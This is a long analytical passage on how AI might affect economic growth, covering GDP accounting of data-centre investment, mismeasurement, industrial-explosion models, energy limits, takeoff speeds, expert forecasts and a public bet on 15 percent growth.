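AI also raises GDP before anyone uses it, because firms build data centres and fill them with chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%* (2026), these four companies planned to invest about $315 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, an increase equal to roughly 1 percent of American GDP. That figure leaves out other companies' investment, but it includes some spending that is not on AI or not in the United States.

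The contribution to American growth is much smaller than 1 percentage point because American companies import most of the equipment. GDP measures what a country produces, and statisticians calculate it as

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If an American company buys $100 million of servers made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100 million, so American GDP does not change. GDP rises only by the value that Americans add, for example by designing the chips, putting up the building and connecting it to the grid. If two thirds of the extra $315 billion paid for imported equipment, the remaining third would add about 0.35 percentage points to American growth.

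Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, argues that American growth would look even flatter without data centres. That is true, but subtracting all data-centre spending from GDP without also removing the related imports makes the rest of the economy look weaker than it is.

Imports and exports cancel out for the world as a whole, because imported servers that add nothing to American GDP count towards Taiwan's. An extra $315 billion is nearly 0.3 percent of world output. It adds less than that to world growth if the builders and factories would otherwise have made something else, or if part of the increase reflects higher chip prices.

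Investment spending also adds to growth only while it keeps rising. If the four companies spent $725 billion again in 2027, their investment would add nothing to that year's growth, though they would own many more chips. GDP is a gross measure, so it includes spending to replace old equipment. If chips last five years, a company with $500 billion of them must spend $100 billion a year to maintain its stock, and GDP counts all of it. Any lasting contribution to growth has to come from what people produce with the chips.

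### What GDP counts and what it misses

AI might already be making people better off in ways that these statistics omit. GDP values things at the prices people pay, so a free chatbot adds nothing to household consumption, however useful it is. If a family gets a will from a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $500, the family has both the will and the $500, but measured spending on legal services falls by $500. GDP recovers only when the family spends the money on something else and the lawyer finds other work.

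If a billion people each got $500 worth of free help from AI a year, GDP would leave out $500 billion of benefits, or 0.4 percent of world output. That is a large benefit, but it is a one-time rise in the level of output. For GDP to understate growth by one percentage point every year, the unmeasured benefits would have to increase by about $1.2 trillion a year.

Statisticians can also miss improvements in quality. They calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. If an AI subscription still costs $20 a month but does twice as much as last year, they should record that its price halved and output doubled. If they miss the improvement, they record no growth. For AI that businesses buy, much of this error cancels out in total GDP. Suppose statisticians underestimate how much AI an accounting firm uses. They then attribute too little of GDP to the AI company and too much to the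 accounting firm, but the total is right as long as they measure the firm's final service correctly.

The output of public services is harder to measure, because most have no market price and statisticians value them at cost. The 44 percent cut in reading work in the Swedish screening trial would look like a fall in output if statisticians estimated the volume of screening from radiologists' hours. If they counted examinations instead, output would stay the same and productivity would rise. Neither method would count the extra cancers found unless statisticians adjusted for quality.

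When a price collapses, the measured growth rate depends on the calculation method, even with perfect data. Suppose AI services make up 1 percent of spending. Over one year, the quantity people use rises tenfold and the price falls by 90 percent, while the rest of the economy does not change. Total output rises by 9 percent at the old prices, but by only 0.9 percent at the new prices, because the extra AI services are now worth little. American statisticians use the geometric mean of the two, which gives 4.9 percent. If they calculated growth every quarter and linked the results, they would get about 2.5 percent, assuming a steady fall in price.

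None of these answers is simply wrong, but linking growth rates measured over short periods comes closest to what people would pay for each extra bit of output at the time. With this method, an enormous increase in something cheap adds little to measured growth, as in the Baumol effect. A hundredfold rise in AI use over a few years is therefore unlikely to produce a similar jump in GDP.

### A mismeasured gain, a lasting limit or a lag

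Mismeasurement can explain at most a small part of the gap between experiments and national accounts. Statisticians also missed much of the value of search engines, online maps and free video calls, so recent growth would look slower than it was only if the missing value had increased. AI may be causing such an increase, but the calculation above suggests that this lowers measured growth by only tenths of a percentage point. Mismeasurement also cannot explain why firms with coding agents complete so few additional tasks, because Chen and Stratton counted the tasks directly.

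Evidence from software gives some support to the idea of a lasting limit. If firms were gradually learning to turn extra code into extra products, releases should keep up better with commits over time, but so far they have not. With autocomplete alone, commits rose by 36 percent and releases by 10 percent. With all three generations of tools, commits rose by 180 percent and releases by only 30 percent. On a logarithmic scale, releases rose three tenths as much as commits in the first case and a quarter as much in the second. But firms have had the least time to adjust to the newest agents. The limit will also last only as long as AI remains weak at reviewing code and deciding what to build, and MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that Demirer and colleagues expect better AI to ease these bottlenecks.

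Those who expect AI to raise productivity only after a lag point to electricity and computers. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882. For decades, many factory owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The big gains came mostly in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Computers followed a similar course. In 1987, as Messer recounts, Robert Solow wrote that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up about a decade later.

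Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. When a firm adopts a new technology, its employees spend time redesigning their work, training and cleaning up data. If 5 percent of its staff do this for two years, the firm sells about 5 percent less than it could have. Its measured productivity falls because statisticians mostly don't count the reorganisation as an investment. Later, the firm benefits from the reorganisation, and measured productivity rises faster than it would if statisticians had counted the earlier effort. Measured growth is therefore too low in the early years and too high in the later ones.

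Messer expects AI's gains to appear in the statistics within five to eight years, compared with the fifteen he gives for computers. He founded an AI company and bases his forecast partly on what he sees among its customers. Karger and colleagues note that even very powerful technologies can take decades to change whole economies. AI may spread faster than electricity did because firms can use it over the internet without rebuilding anything, but this helps less where the delay comes from reorganising people.

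A lag is the most plausible of the three explanations for AI's small effect so far, mainly because AI still does so little of all work. If people use AI for only 1.4 percent of their work, its effect would be small even without hidden output or a permanent bottleneck. But the history of electricity and computers is a weak guide to what comes next. Technologies that never raised productivity also had no visible effect at first, and people rarely cite them as precedents. When electricity and computers eventually raised productivity growth, they added about one percentage point a year for roughly a decade, and then growth slowed again. If AI follows the same course, it should produce a boom of about that size. Predicting that growth will stay high requires a different argument, such as automated research or machines that build machines.

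## How fast machines, energy and materials could double

An economy that grows by 30 percent a year doubles its output every 2.6 years. Unless its factories and power stations become much more productive, it has to double their number in the same time. If its stock of equipment grew by only 10 percent a year, output per machine would have to rise by 18 percent a year to make up the difference. Machines that build machines can therefore raise the growth rate only as far as construction, mining and energy supply can expand to match.

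### The fastest growth on record

Whole economies have grown much more slowly than single industries. The last two rows of the table come from Epoch AI.

| What grew | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| China's GDP, 1980–2010 | 10% | 7.3 years |
| American GDP, 1939–1944 | 14% | 5.3 years |
| American military aircraft built per year, 1940–1944 | 100% | 1 year |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 150% | 9 months |
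| Computing capacity of the largest AI data centre, since August 2024 | 230% | 7 months |

Both records depended on conditions that a world economy at the technological frontier would lack. China adopted technology that other countries had invented, moved hundreds of millions of people from farms to cities, and invested around 40 percent of its output. The United States entered the war years with about one worker in seven unemployed and many factories idle. Its growth peaked at 18.9 percent in 1942, and output fell once the government stopped buying weapons. Apart from small oil producers such as Guyana, no country has sustained growth near 30 percent.

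The AI figures measure computing power, which grows partly because chips get better. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled. On a logarithmic scale, extra chips explain a little under three quarters of that increase. The physical industry is therefore growing more slowly than its computing power. Growth in computing power has also slowed, with Epoch AI estimating that quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since.

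### Why one industry can outrun the rest

American carmakers stopped building civilian cars in early 1942 and switched their plants to making aircraft engines, tanks and bombers. Aircraft production could double every year because the government took existing workers, steel and machine tools from other uses.

A small industry can double every year for a while without much effect on the rest of the economy. If the industry starts at 1 percent of an economy that grows by 3 percent a year, the rest still grows by 2 percent in the first year. The rest shrinks by nearly 1 percent in the third year and by 13 percent in the fifth.

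AI firms are already drawing on outside resources. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Beyond that point they must use up reserves, borrow or sell shares. The world economy can't borrow, hire workers or buy machinery from outside itself. It can double only as fast as it can make more of everything it needs, so a nine-month doubling in chips is poor evidence that GDP could double at a similar pace.

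### Factories that build factories

If robots did all the work, factories could produce their own workforce along with steel, machine tools and power stations. How fast such an industry could double depends on its payback time, the time it takes to produce as much as it cost to build. If it reinvests everything and nothing wears out, an industry with a payback time of P years grows at a continuous rate of 1/P and doubles every 0.69 × P years. New equipment also takes time to build and install. If the average delay is L years, the growth rate g solves

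g × e^(gL) = 1/P

With a payback time of 15 months and no construction delay, the industry doubles in about ten months. A six-month delay raises that to 14 months, and a two-year delay to 22. Delays slow growth more when growth is fast, because capital that sits half-built for a year can't produce more capital during that year.

The payback time has to cover the entire supply chain. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) considers a $30,000 robot that works around the clock, replaces labour costing $30 an hour and so pays for itself in six weeks. This does not imply a doubling every month, because the robot needs machines, materials and electricity to earn that money, and those take much longer to reproduce. Its earnings would also fall as robots became plentiful.

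Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe three stages. AI first directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and with roughly current technology the robot economy copies itself about once a year. Much later, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. Fruit fly populations can double their total mass in one to three days, which shows that such speeds are physically possible. But flies eat food that plants have already made, while an industry has to refine its own metals.

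Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar figure for the robot stage with a more careful method. Binder combines the 2017 US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, with data on each industry's equipment and buildings. Binder then adds the robots and computers needed to replace every worker and calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together, a problem whose mathematics John von Neumann worked out in the 1930s. The table gives results from Binder's more detailed posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, with each row adding an obstacle to those above it.

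| What the calculation includes | Doubling time, plants run as today (years) | Doubling time, plants staffed day and night (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Twice as much capital for mining and fuel | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Delays in delivery and construction | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume about half of what could be reinvested | 3.0 | 2.2 |

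Consumption affects growth more than any of the physical obstacles do. If plants keep today's hours and half the surplus is consumed, the economy grows by about 26 percent a year, slightly below the threshold for explosive growth. Round-the-clock staffing, which *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares to wartime mobilisation, raises growth to 38 percent. Binder's article gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. The calculation gives roughly the same figure when the delays are left out.

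These rates are far above those the full-automation formula gave earlier, mainly because people today consume most of what they produce. With capital worth three years of output, an economy that reinvested everything would already grow by about 28 percent a year. Binder's economy grows faster still because it consists largely of construction, machinery and metals. Robot manufacturing makes up 1.4 percent of its output and data centres 0.5 percent, so even if both cost ten times as much, the doubling time would rise only from 1.2 to 2.1 years at today's plant hours.

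A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes firms can choose production methods better suited to robots and estimates doubling times of four to eight months.

The calculation estimates the maximum rate at which an automated economy could grow using present methods, not the rate at which one would grow. China offers a partial check, because for decades its factories could draw on a huge supply of rural labour. It invested heavily and still grew by only 10 percent a year. Much of that investment went into housing, roads and railways, which don't produce more factories, so China's record doesn't refute Binder's figure. But it suggests that even a country with plentiful workers and a government committed to growth will fall far short of the maximum.

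### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and services, and too little machinery and metal, to start growing at the maximum rate. *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the shift toward machinery and metal sector by sector, and Binder concludes that total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. At first, investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods. Factories might even hire more people during the boom.

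The time it takes to build factories would slow growth less than one might expect. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years. Materials arrive throughout construction, so the average delay is about half the building time. If buildings took four years, the round-the-clock economy would double in 1.4 years instead of 0.9, before counting other delays.

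Permit delays could slow growth more. If an economy doubled every year and approvals took two years, it would have to apply for four times as many sites as it was currently opening, and permit offices would have to grow as fast as the economy. Factories could move to places with looser rules, as Binder expects, but power lines, ports and mines are harder to move.

Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that advanced chip production is so complex, and its lead times so long, that more money alone may not be enough to double it every year. The reply was that chips account for only a small part of the capital required. That holds only if AI needs about as much computing power as a human brain, and published estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of up to 10,000. If AI workers needed a thousand times the central estimate, chips would slow growth severely until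 the technology improved.

### Metals and fuel

The historian Ian Morris, quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that today's economy could not simply grow thirtyfold, because there aren't enough of the resources it uses. Growth of 3.5 percent a year would make it that large within a century, and growth of 30 percent would do so in 13 years.

Copper is the clearest example of a metal becoming harder to mine. Miners have used up the richest deposits, and the average grade of ore has fallen from about 2 percent copper in 1900 to 0.5 percent. Halving the grade means digging and crushing twice as much rock for each tonne of copper. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that in an economy ten times today's size, the grade would fall to about 0.15 percent and mining a tonne of copper would take 3.3 times as much equipment. Below 0.1 percent, most copper is spread through the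 minerals of ordinary rock instead of forming separate grains, and extracting it could take hundreds of times as much energy.

But aluminium, which makes up 8 percent of the Earth's crust, can replace copper in most electrical uses. Mining also accounts for only about 1 percent of output. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the expected decline in ore grades over the first several doublings would lengthen the doubling time by little more than a week. That estimate includes the extra equipment needed but not the ten years or more that a new mine often takes to open.

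Oil would run short much sooner, since building enough capital for a fourfold expansion would largely exhaust the reserves. Burning coal instead would do enormous damage to the climate. Switching to nuclear power raises the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.4 years, and solar power with four hours of battery storage raises it to 1.5. A reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* accepts this in its reply, so growth on solar power would be slower than the table of results implies.

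The energy needed to build power plants also limits how fast they can expand. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the energy payback time to study faster growth. This is the time a power source takes to generate the energy that went into building it, roughly a year for solar panels in sunny places. At that payback time, expanding solar power by 30 percent a year would absorb about a quarter of the electricity the panels produced, and doubling it every year would absorb about 70 percent.

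### Who would buy the output?

Binder measures physical output and doesn't convert it into GDP, which could grow much more slowly. Suppose manufactured goods start at 30 percent of consumer spending and their output doubles every year, while services grow by 2 percent a year. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, total consumption grows by about 20 percent in the first year but by less than 3 percent in the sixth, because goods become cheaper and take up a shrinking share of spending (the Baumol effect). GDP can keep pace with physical output only while somebody keeps buying machines to build more machines.

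One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked "who is buying a car every other day?" Others answered that countries and companies might expand without limit to compete with one another, militarily or otherwise. The Foundation for American Innovation expects expansion to be limited in an ordinary market economy. If the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption, profits would collapse, and the result would resemble China's empty housing developments.

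Demand probably wouldn't stop the first few doublings. According to Binder, bringing everyone up to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is more than three doublings. But poor people can buy those goods only if they receive a share of the income. After three doublings, the case for continued fast growth depends increasingly on rivalry or on wants that nobody has yet.

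### How many doublings the Earth has room for

People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use rose in step with output, both could grow 6,000-fold, or about twelve and a half doublings, before energy use matched the sunlight absorbed.

| Growth of energy use per year | Years until it equals 1% of absorbed sunlight | Years until it equals all of it |
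|---|---|---|
| 3% | 139 | 294 |
| 10% | 43 | 91 |
| 30% | 16 | 33 |
| 100% | 6 | 13 |

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Energy from nuclear fusion, or any source other than the sunlight that already reaches the Earth, would add to the heat the planet has to radiate into space. Using as much of it as the planet absorbs from sunlight would double that heat and warm the Earth by around 50 degrees Celsius. Using just 1 percent as much would warm it nearly as strongly as the greenhouse gases people have added so far. Solar panels on the ground mostly avoid this problem, because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway, but they can't collect more energy than falls on them.

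Industry in space could release its heat away from Earth, but energy use growing by 30 percent a year would still reach the Sun's entire output within about 120 years.

These limits restrict the number of doublings rather than their speed. They allow growth of 30 percent a year for a couple of decades, which would make the world hundreds of times richer, but growth could not continue at that rate forever on Earth unless each unit of output needed ever less energy.

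Economists call that separation decoupling, and some of it is already happening. Energy use per unit of world output has fallen by between 1 and 2 percent a year in recent decades. If it kept falling by 1.5 percent a year while output grew at 3 percent, energy use would match absorbed sunlight in about 600 years instead of 294. If output grew at 30 percent, it would take 35 years instead of 33. To keep energy use constant at that growth rate, energy use per unit of output would have to halve every 2.6 years.

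Computing has managed something like that for decades, but heavy industry cannot. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours, and the theoretical minimum is around 6, so even a perfect process would cut energy use by only about 60 percent. An economy of robots building robots would consist largely of such industries. Decoupling is therefore a strong reply to the energy limit at 3 percent growth but a weak one at 30, unless most of the extra output is software, entertainment or other things that need little material.

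### Two percent for ten thousand years

Decoupling also faces a limit over a long enough period. Karnofsky calculates in *This Can't Go On* that if the economy grew by 2 percent a year for another 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Karnofsky also cites a calculation that energy use growing at 2.3 percent a year would match the combined output of all the stars in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

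Some readers replied that value doesn't need atoms, because people can keep making better things from the same materials. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky accepts that this is possible in principle and asks how much better those things would have to be. If the best second of someone's life were worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and every atom in the galaxy were a person who spent a whole year in that state, an economy growing at 2 percent a year would still have to exceed their combined value after about 9,150 years.

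The argument makes it very hard to believe that modern growth can continue for ten thousand years, about as long as farming has existed. Karnofsky names stagnation, a growth explosion and collapse as the possible endings, and thinks an explosion would fit the long historical trend. The arithmetic doesn't make any of the three more likely than the others. Growth could fade slowly from now on, and we can infer almost nothing about growth in this century from a limit that may be ten thousand years away.

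### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

If growth did speed up, it might pass through intermediate rates slowly enough for people to notice, or it might jump. In a February 2018 post called "Takeoff Speeds", the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff gradual if world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. To double in four years, the world economy would have to grow by an average of 19 percent a year, the rate the United States reached in its best year of the Second World War.

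If growth went from 3 percent to 10 percent and then to 100 percent in consecutive years, the takeoff would be abrupt, because output would have risen by only about a fifth in the four years before the one-year doubling. Christiano expected a gradual takeoff because he thought very powerful AI would follow somewhat weaker AI that was already useful enough to speed up the economy. He still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

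Earlier accelerations mostly came with warning of this sort, though Kokotajlo found a borderline case in a check for the research group AI Impacts. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. But it had doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200, and then fallen back. The data for those centuries are too poor to settle the case.

Growth can be gradual by Christiano's definition and still feel very sudden. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can replace people perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output grows by 3 percent a year, total output grows by about 6, 11, 24, 53 and 101 percent in successive years. Output more than doubles in the first four years, before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff counts as gradual.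 Yet at the end of the second year, when growth is only 11 percent, that one-year doubling is just two years away. The physical economy makes this path unlikely, because power stations, mines and factories would have to expand almost as quickly as output. In Binder's simulation of the change to an automated economy, electricity doubles in four years and then again in two, which would give people longer to react.

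## Forecasts, bets and market prices

Few forecasters expect growth by 2050 to come close to the doubling every two or three years that an automated economy might be capable of. Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI specialists, accurate forecasters and the public how fast the American economy would grow. The median answer in every group was about 2.5 percent a year up to 2030, barely above the recent 2.4 percent. Much higher forecasts come mainly from people who build AI or invest in it, and a few people have bet money on such forecasts.

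### Five groups and three scenarios

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Answering took eight hours on average. Respondents first forecast growth taking everything into account, then forecast it again for three scenarios of what AI can do by 2030:

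- Slow: AI is a capable assistant. It does half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- Moderate: AI does nearly all programming jobs that take a person five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere people can drive.
- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It shortens years of research to months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

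An ability counts only if AI can perform it as cheaply and reliably as a person. The table shows median forecasts of average annual growth over the five years up to each date. It groups employees of AI companies and policy researchers together as AI experts.

| Group | 2030 | 2050 | 2030, rapid scenario | 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
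| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The median economist's forecast of 2.5 percent growth for 2050 is close to the current rate, but it is higher than the two official forecasts Karger and colleagues found for the late 2040s, which are 1.3 and 1.6 percent. If those official forecasts assume that AI will add little to growth, the median economist expects AI to add about one percentage point.

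The economists' forecast for the rapid scenario is more surprising, because AI would outperform people at most tasks by 2030 and yet growth twenty years later would be only 3.5 percent. One extra percentage point of annual growth for twenty years makes an economy about a fifth larger. The weak-links formula gives a similar gain if all cognitive work becomes infinitely productive, the elasticity of substitution is 0.3 and displaced workers do not take other jobs. But robots in the rapid scenario can also do much of the physical work, so the formula would imply a larger gain for that scenario.

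Karger and colleagues report that economists thought slow adoption of AI, an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips would hold growth back. Some doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy has sustained it. The timing of the questions may also matter, because they cover 2025–2029 and 2045–2049 and would miss a boom in the 2030s that faded by 2045.

Individual economists were also very unsure. In the rapid scenario, the median economist's 80 percent range for growth in 2050 ran from 1 to 7 percent. For AI experts it ran from 2.3 to 9.3 percent.

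The sample is a reason for caution because about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates. Weighting the answers by experience and location changed little, but it cannot correct for differences in interest in AI. The analysis also capped growth forecasts at 10 percent when it combined respondents' ranges, so the combined ranges treat a forecast of 11 percent growth the same as one of 30 percent.

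Economists gave the rapid scenario 14 percent on average, the moderate one 47 percent and the slow one 39 percent. These are the chances that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match for the world in 2030, which is different from the chance that AI will have every ability on the list. The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey, changed the wording of a similar result from another panel after a reader objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

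### What forecasters expected later in 2026

The other panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, answers new questions every month. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers June and July 2026. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5 percent in 2050 and emerging and developing economies by about 6 percent. These figures imply world growth of roughly 5.5 percent, which would double output every 13 years. The median expert also gives a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies would grow by at least 10 percent in that scenario.

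Rich countries would gain about three percentage points over their recent growth rate, while developing countries would gain about 1.6 points over their 2025 rate. Some panelists thought robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, so developing countries could no longer grow by moving workers from farms to factories, as China and others did. If so, some of the extra growth in rich countries would displace growth that would have helped developing countries catch up.

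Expectations about AI itself have risen. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers April and May 2026, experts gave AI a 35 percent chance of mattering at least as much as agriculture by 2040. They still thought AI was most likely to matter about as much as electricity. Their median date for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives this century, was 2050. The definition covers only non-physical work.

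These forecasters have tended to underestimate how fast AI will improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, but AI experts did too. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen months.

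That record covers forecasts of what AI can do, and the same forecasters may rank differently on its economic effects. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who have forecast AI's abilities well have done worse on politics, culture and the economy. Extending a steady trend works well for forecasting computing power, but the steadiest trend in American growth is 2 percent a year, so the same method would predict no acceleration.

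### Do people disagree about AI or about economics?

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. Eleven of them lie between 0.07 and 1.5 percentage points. The other three are 2.8 points from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 18 points from Korinek and Suh's scenario of full automation within twenty years, and 30 points from Epoch AI's GATE model. A later version of the collection separates economists from "AI insiders". According to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), nearly all the economists' estimates are below 3 percent a year, while the insiders' are much higher, some at 30 percent.

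The small estimates agree partly because they share inputs. An IMF study of Europe and the Penn Wharton projection both use Acemoglu's figure of 23 percent for the share of suitable tasks where using AI is profitable. The Bank for International Settlements assumed its figure of 1.5 points rather than estimating it, citing Goldman Sachs and Baily and colleagues. Some of the large numbers are not forecasts. Cunningham quotes Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, as saying that he does not personally expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

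Cunningham thinks the two camps mostly agree about how the economy works but expect different things from AI. Acemoglu assumes that AI will affect about 5 percent of tasks within ten years, while GATE allows it to take over all tasks eventually. If these economists accepted the insiders' view of AI, their growth forecasts should rise towards the insiders'.

Karger and colleagues tested this by giving everyone the same scenarios. A person's overall forecast is roughly an average of the growth they expect in each scenario, weighted by how likely they think the scenario is. People can therefore differ in the weights, which reflect beliefs about AI, or in the growth rates, which reflect beliefs about the economy. In a variance decomposition, which measures how much of the spread each kind of difference explains, the growth rates accounted for most of the disagreement about the long run.

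Disagreement about how fast the economy would grow in the rapid scenario can affect forecasts more than disagreement about how likely the scenario is. Half of the economists gave it a chance of between 7 and 20 percent. In a simplified example, if one economist says 7 percent and another says 20, but both expect growth of 3.5 percent in the rapid scenario and 2.5 percent otherwise, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.13 percentage points. If they instead agree on a 14 percent chance and on growth outside the scenario, but one expects the scenario to bring growth of 2.5 percent and the other 8 percent, their forecasts differ by nearly 0.8 points.

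Each explanation can be right about a different group. Cunningham compares published estimates that make very different assumptions about AI, and some don't consider anything like the rapid scenario. The survey respondents had more similar expectations about AI, so disagreement about economics explained more of the variation. The decomposition may also count some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics, because "most" cognitive and physical tasks could mean 70 percent or 99 percent, which makes a very large difference under the weak-links formula.

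Still, beliefs about AI explain only part of the disagreement over growth. When told to assume rapid AI progress, economists raised their growth forecasts only to 3.5 percent and AI experts only to 5.3 percent, far below 15 or 30 percent. Moll and Imas have high expectations of AI but put growth at only 4 to 5 percent. When Korinek and colleagues fed the public's expectations about AI into their model, they got growth of 5.3 percent by 2030, but the public in Karger's survey forecast 2.4 percent when asked directly. Much of that gap probably comes from different assumptions about how much AI's abilities would raise economic output.

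Discussion has not brought superforecasters and AI experts closer to agreement. In a 2022 tournament described in Asterisk, 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100. Participants read one another's arguments and could win money for predicting the other group's answers. The superforecasters' median estimate fell from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, while the AI experts' median stayed at 25 percent. In a follow-up, 22 people each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to state the other side's case, and their views did not converge either.

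The *Asterisk* essay concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak, so people rightly stay close to their starting beliefs. Anyone who starts from 150 years of steady American growth needs strong evidence to expect 15 percent growth, and a model that can produce either result depending on its inputs doesn't provide it. The same difference in starting beliefs appeared in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in *Asterisk*. Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth once AI automates most work at 65 percent, while the economist Matt Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent.

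### Forecasts from AI developers

Moll and Imas report that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in the opinion pages of *The New York Times* on 12 February 2026 that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who now runs a fund that invests in AI, wrote that the coming decade "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". Elon Musk, whose companies build AI models and data centres, endorsed the post about "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

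All three would benefit if investors believed them. They also know more than outsiders about systems that companies have not yet released, and Todd's comparison suggests that company leaders have been only slightly too optimistic about AI's abilities. But Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's "could" does not specify a probability, so growth of 3 percent in every future year would not prove either of them wrong.

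Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under conditions resembling a singularity, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). That requires real growth of about 8 percent a year if he meant today's prices, or about 6 percent if the figure includes ordinary inflation. The figure is close to GDP in the extreme Anthropic scenario, so the two should not count as separate evidence.

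People often treat predictions about AI's abilities as growth forecasts. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, wrote in its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. Its members put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. Both could happen by those dates and growth could still stay below 5 percent for years, if Moll and Imas are right about the rest of the economy.

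Some independent forecasts lie between the economists' and the developers' figures. The labour economist Gad Levanon expects American growth of 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if there is no recession (EconoTimes, *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook*, 2026). He expects a second investment boom as companies build products that use AI, including robots and driverless vehicles.

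### Betting on 15 percent

To make a bet, forecasters must specify a number, a date and a source of data. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms that Benjamin Moll, William MacAskill and three others agreed to on 15 and 16 August 2026. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above its highest level in any quarter a year or more earlier.

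| For fast growth | Stake | Against | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

The parties measure growth from the peak, so a 10 percent fall followed by a 16 percent rise would count as growth of only 4 percent. The population figure includes only human beings, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. The stakes are adjusted for inflation, but the parties set no money aside, so payment depends on trust. In November, EconoTimes reported different stakes and named two participants, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the economist Robin Hanson, neither of whom appears in the August document.

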